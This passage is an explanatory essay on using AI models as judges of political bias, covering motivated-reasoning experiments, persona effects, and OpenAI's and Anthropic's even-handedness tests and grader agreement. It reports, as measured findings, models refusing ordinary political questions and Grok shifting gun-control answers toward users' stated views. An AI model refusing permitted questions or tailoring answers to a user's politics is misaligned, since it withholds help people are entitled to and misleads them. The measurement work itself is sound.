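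This is only modest evidence that an AI judge would be impartial. The experiments measured support for policies, and following one's party on a policy isn't a factual error. Some of the manipulations also relied on subjects having a party affiliation to justify, which a model without a party lacks.

The models weren't especially good judges either. Their ratings often failed to distinguish the arguments the original researchers had classed as strong from those they had classed as weak. Their opinions also followed their own ratings less closely than people's opinions followed theirs. These were mostly small, cheap models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and today's best models may well do better.

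Many of the models also declined to answer, and only three of the ten answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons. Refusals often depended on the prompt's content. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku declined only when the prompt appealed to party identity. A developer whose judge skips some political items would need to know which ones, because the remaining labels could be skewed.

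### Giving the judge a party

Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) did find a human-like bias, in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. They told eight models to answer as eight different personas, which covered four political and demographic attributes. The models judged whether headlines were true and interpreted numerical evidence, including a table on gun control like Kahan's. Models with a persona were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to read the gun-control evidence correctly when the right answer suited that persona's politics. Both figures are the largest effects, not averages. Prompts intended to reduce the bias were largely ineffective.

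Both results can be true. A model without a persona has no group to protect, but a model told to answer as a conservative predicts what a conservative would write. Its training data includes a lot of text in which partisans misread evidence, so it can reproduce their mistakes without having their motives.

One result from Pate and colleagues complicates this explanation. When they gave models personas with the party, ideology and other traits of the original participants, the models' results still didn't match the human ones. But they tried this only in the experiment on fracking and nanotubes, where models without personas had supported both technologies under almost every condition. Their test, whether models matched the order of twelve human averages, was also stricter than testing whether opposing personas read a table differently.

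Personas also affect labelling. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models left-wing and right-wing personas and had them look for hate speech against political groups. With a left-wing persona, a small Llama model flagged more posts, whichever group they attacked. What a larger Llama model flagged depended more on which side the post attacked, which looks more like partisanship.

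Giving AI judges personas to simulate a politically mixed panel seems unwise, since it could bring back partisan errors without faithfully representing real partisans. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, personas modeled on real judges didn't reproduce those judges' mistakes.

An AI judge may also be influenced by the user's politics in the conversation it is judging. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had simulated users reveal their views on abortion and then ask about gun control. On a scale from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control), Grok's answers averaged 3.1 for strongly anti-abortion users and between 4.5 and 5.3 for everyone else. No other model showed a clear similar shift, though one refused every gun question. These models were answering users rather than judging answers, but hiding the user's politics from an AI judge would be an easy precaution.

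### How companies test for even-handedness

AI companies already use AI judges to measure political bias in their finished models. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles. On immigration, for example, the questions ranged from one that called border enforcement racist to one that called migration an invasion. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

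- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another where several views are legitimate
- refusing political questions without good reason

The older models scored up to 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers to emotionally charged liberal questions were less neutral than answers to charged conservative ones.

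OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, but that is a share of all answers, and most conversations aren't political. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts politics, policy and social issues at about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude. If ChatGPT's share were similar, fewer than about one in 600 of its political answers would show signs of bias, which is still low.

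Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides, such as asking for a case for Democratic healthcare policy and a case for the Republican one. A model does badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The company ran 1,350 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

| Model | Pairs graded even-handed |
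|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% and 96% for two newer Claude models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial from an automated news site, reports that three Claude models had reached 99% by October. The site also ran its own test with 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and graders from other companies judged two of those three models even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as low as 82%.

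Anthropic trains its models to be even-handed as well as testing them for it, so the scores partly measure how well that training worked. They don't show that a model is neutral in other ways, because it could argue equally well for either side on request and still favour one when nobody specifies a side. The Washington Post test mentioned earlier used ordinary political questions, and the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly all of them with only left-leaning arguments (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

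Equal treatment isn't always accurate either. If one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they don't, honest answers will not contain equally strong evidence. OpenAI limits its rule on one-sided coverage to questions with more than one legitimate view, and Anthropic separately asks for factual accuracy. In both cases, somebody has to separate the factual questions from the contested ones before the grader can be fair.

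### Who checks the grader?

OpenAI checked its grader against reference answers that the company had written to illustrate its own standards, and even those answers didn't get a perfect score. This check shows whether the grader applies OpenAI's idea of objectivity, but not whether people outside the company would share it.

Anthropic found that its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. But the six models' average score was about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time, so 92% agreement is only about 10 points better than chance.

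The graders disagreed partly about what even-handedness means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed because one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A conservative who asked for an essay and got a paragraph about how complicated the issue is would probably agree with Claude's grade.

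Graders can also agree because they share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used a Grok model, a GPT model and a Claude model as judges, chosen for their different leanings. They agreed closely (κ = 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, they gave a clearly left-wing answer an average of +50, a clearly right-wing one −62 and a supposedly balanced one +15.5. Either all three judges misplace the centre or the balanced answer leaned slightly left, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

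*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models discuss international conflicts, checked its judge more thoroughly. Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of answers for signs that a model favoured one country. The researchers didn't test any Claude models, so the judge never graded its own family. When they repeated the grading with a judge from another company, the two judges ranked the tested models consistently. Hiding the countries' names made little difference, which is good evidence that the judge wasn't favouring particular countries. Claude's scores also agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators.

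A company could do the same with parties by replacing their names with "Party X" and "Party Y". It could also ask Democrats and Republicans to grade a sample of pairs, then report how often the AI grader agreed with each group. If the grader agreed much more often with one party, the company would know that its test might not look neutral to the other, but it still wouldn't know which party was right.

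### The same lean in every copy

An AI judge should solve some of the problems with human raters. It doesn't get tired, and it has no standing in a political party to protect. Swap tests are also easier, because a model can judge both versions of an item in separate sessions without remembering the first.

But adding more copies of one AI judge can't balance its political lean, so a mildly biased judge can do more damage than a balanced group of more biased people. Under the earlier formula for a rater's politics, if answer A is truly better than answer B by 0.4, a group split evenly between the parties, with the average loyalty found in psychology experiments (about 0.58), would choose A 59% of the time. An AI judge with a smaller but fixed lean of 0.5 against A would give A only a 48% chance. If the developer recorded only the judge's more likely choice, every copy would pick B.

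Using judges from several companies helps only if they lean in different directions. Most leading models lean left of centre, so *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) combined Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral to get a mix of leanings. Even Grok may not offset the others, since some evaluations class it as right-leaning and others place it left of centre with most models.

A fixed lean is at least easy to measure on checkable facts. Ten congruent and ten incongruent items reveal very little about a human rater's lean, but an AI judge can answer 1,000 of each in an afternoon, which would cut the standard error of the accuracy gap between the two sets to about 2 percentage points. The developer could then correct the lean or choose another judge.

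Questions of value have no answer key against which to measure an AI judge's political lean. If the labels are supposed to be the public's votes, as in Coyne's authority model, an AI judge has no right to cast them. It could at most predict how people would vote, and the models that Pate and colleagues tested were poor at predicting how new information would change people's political opinions.
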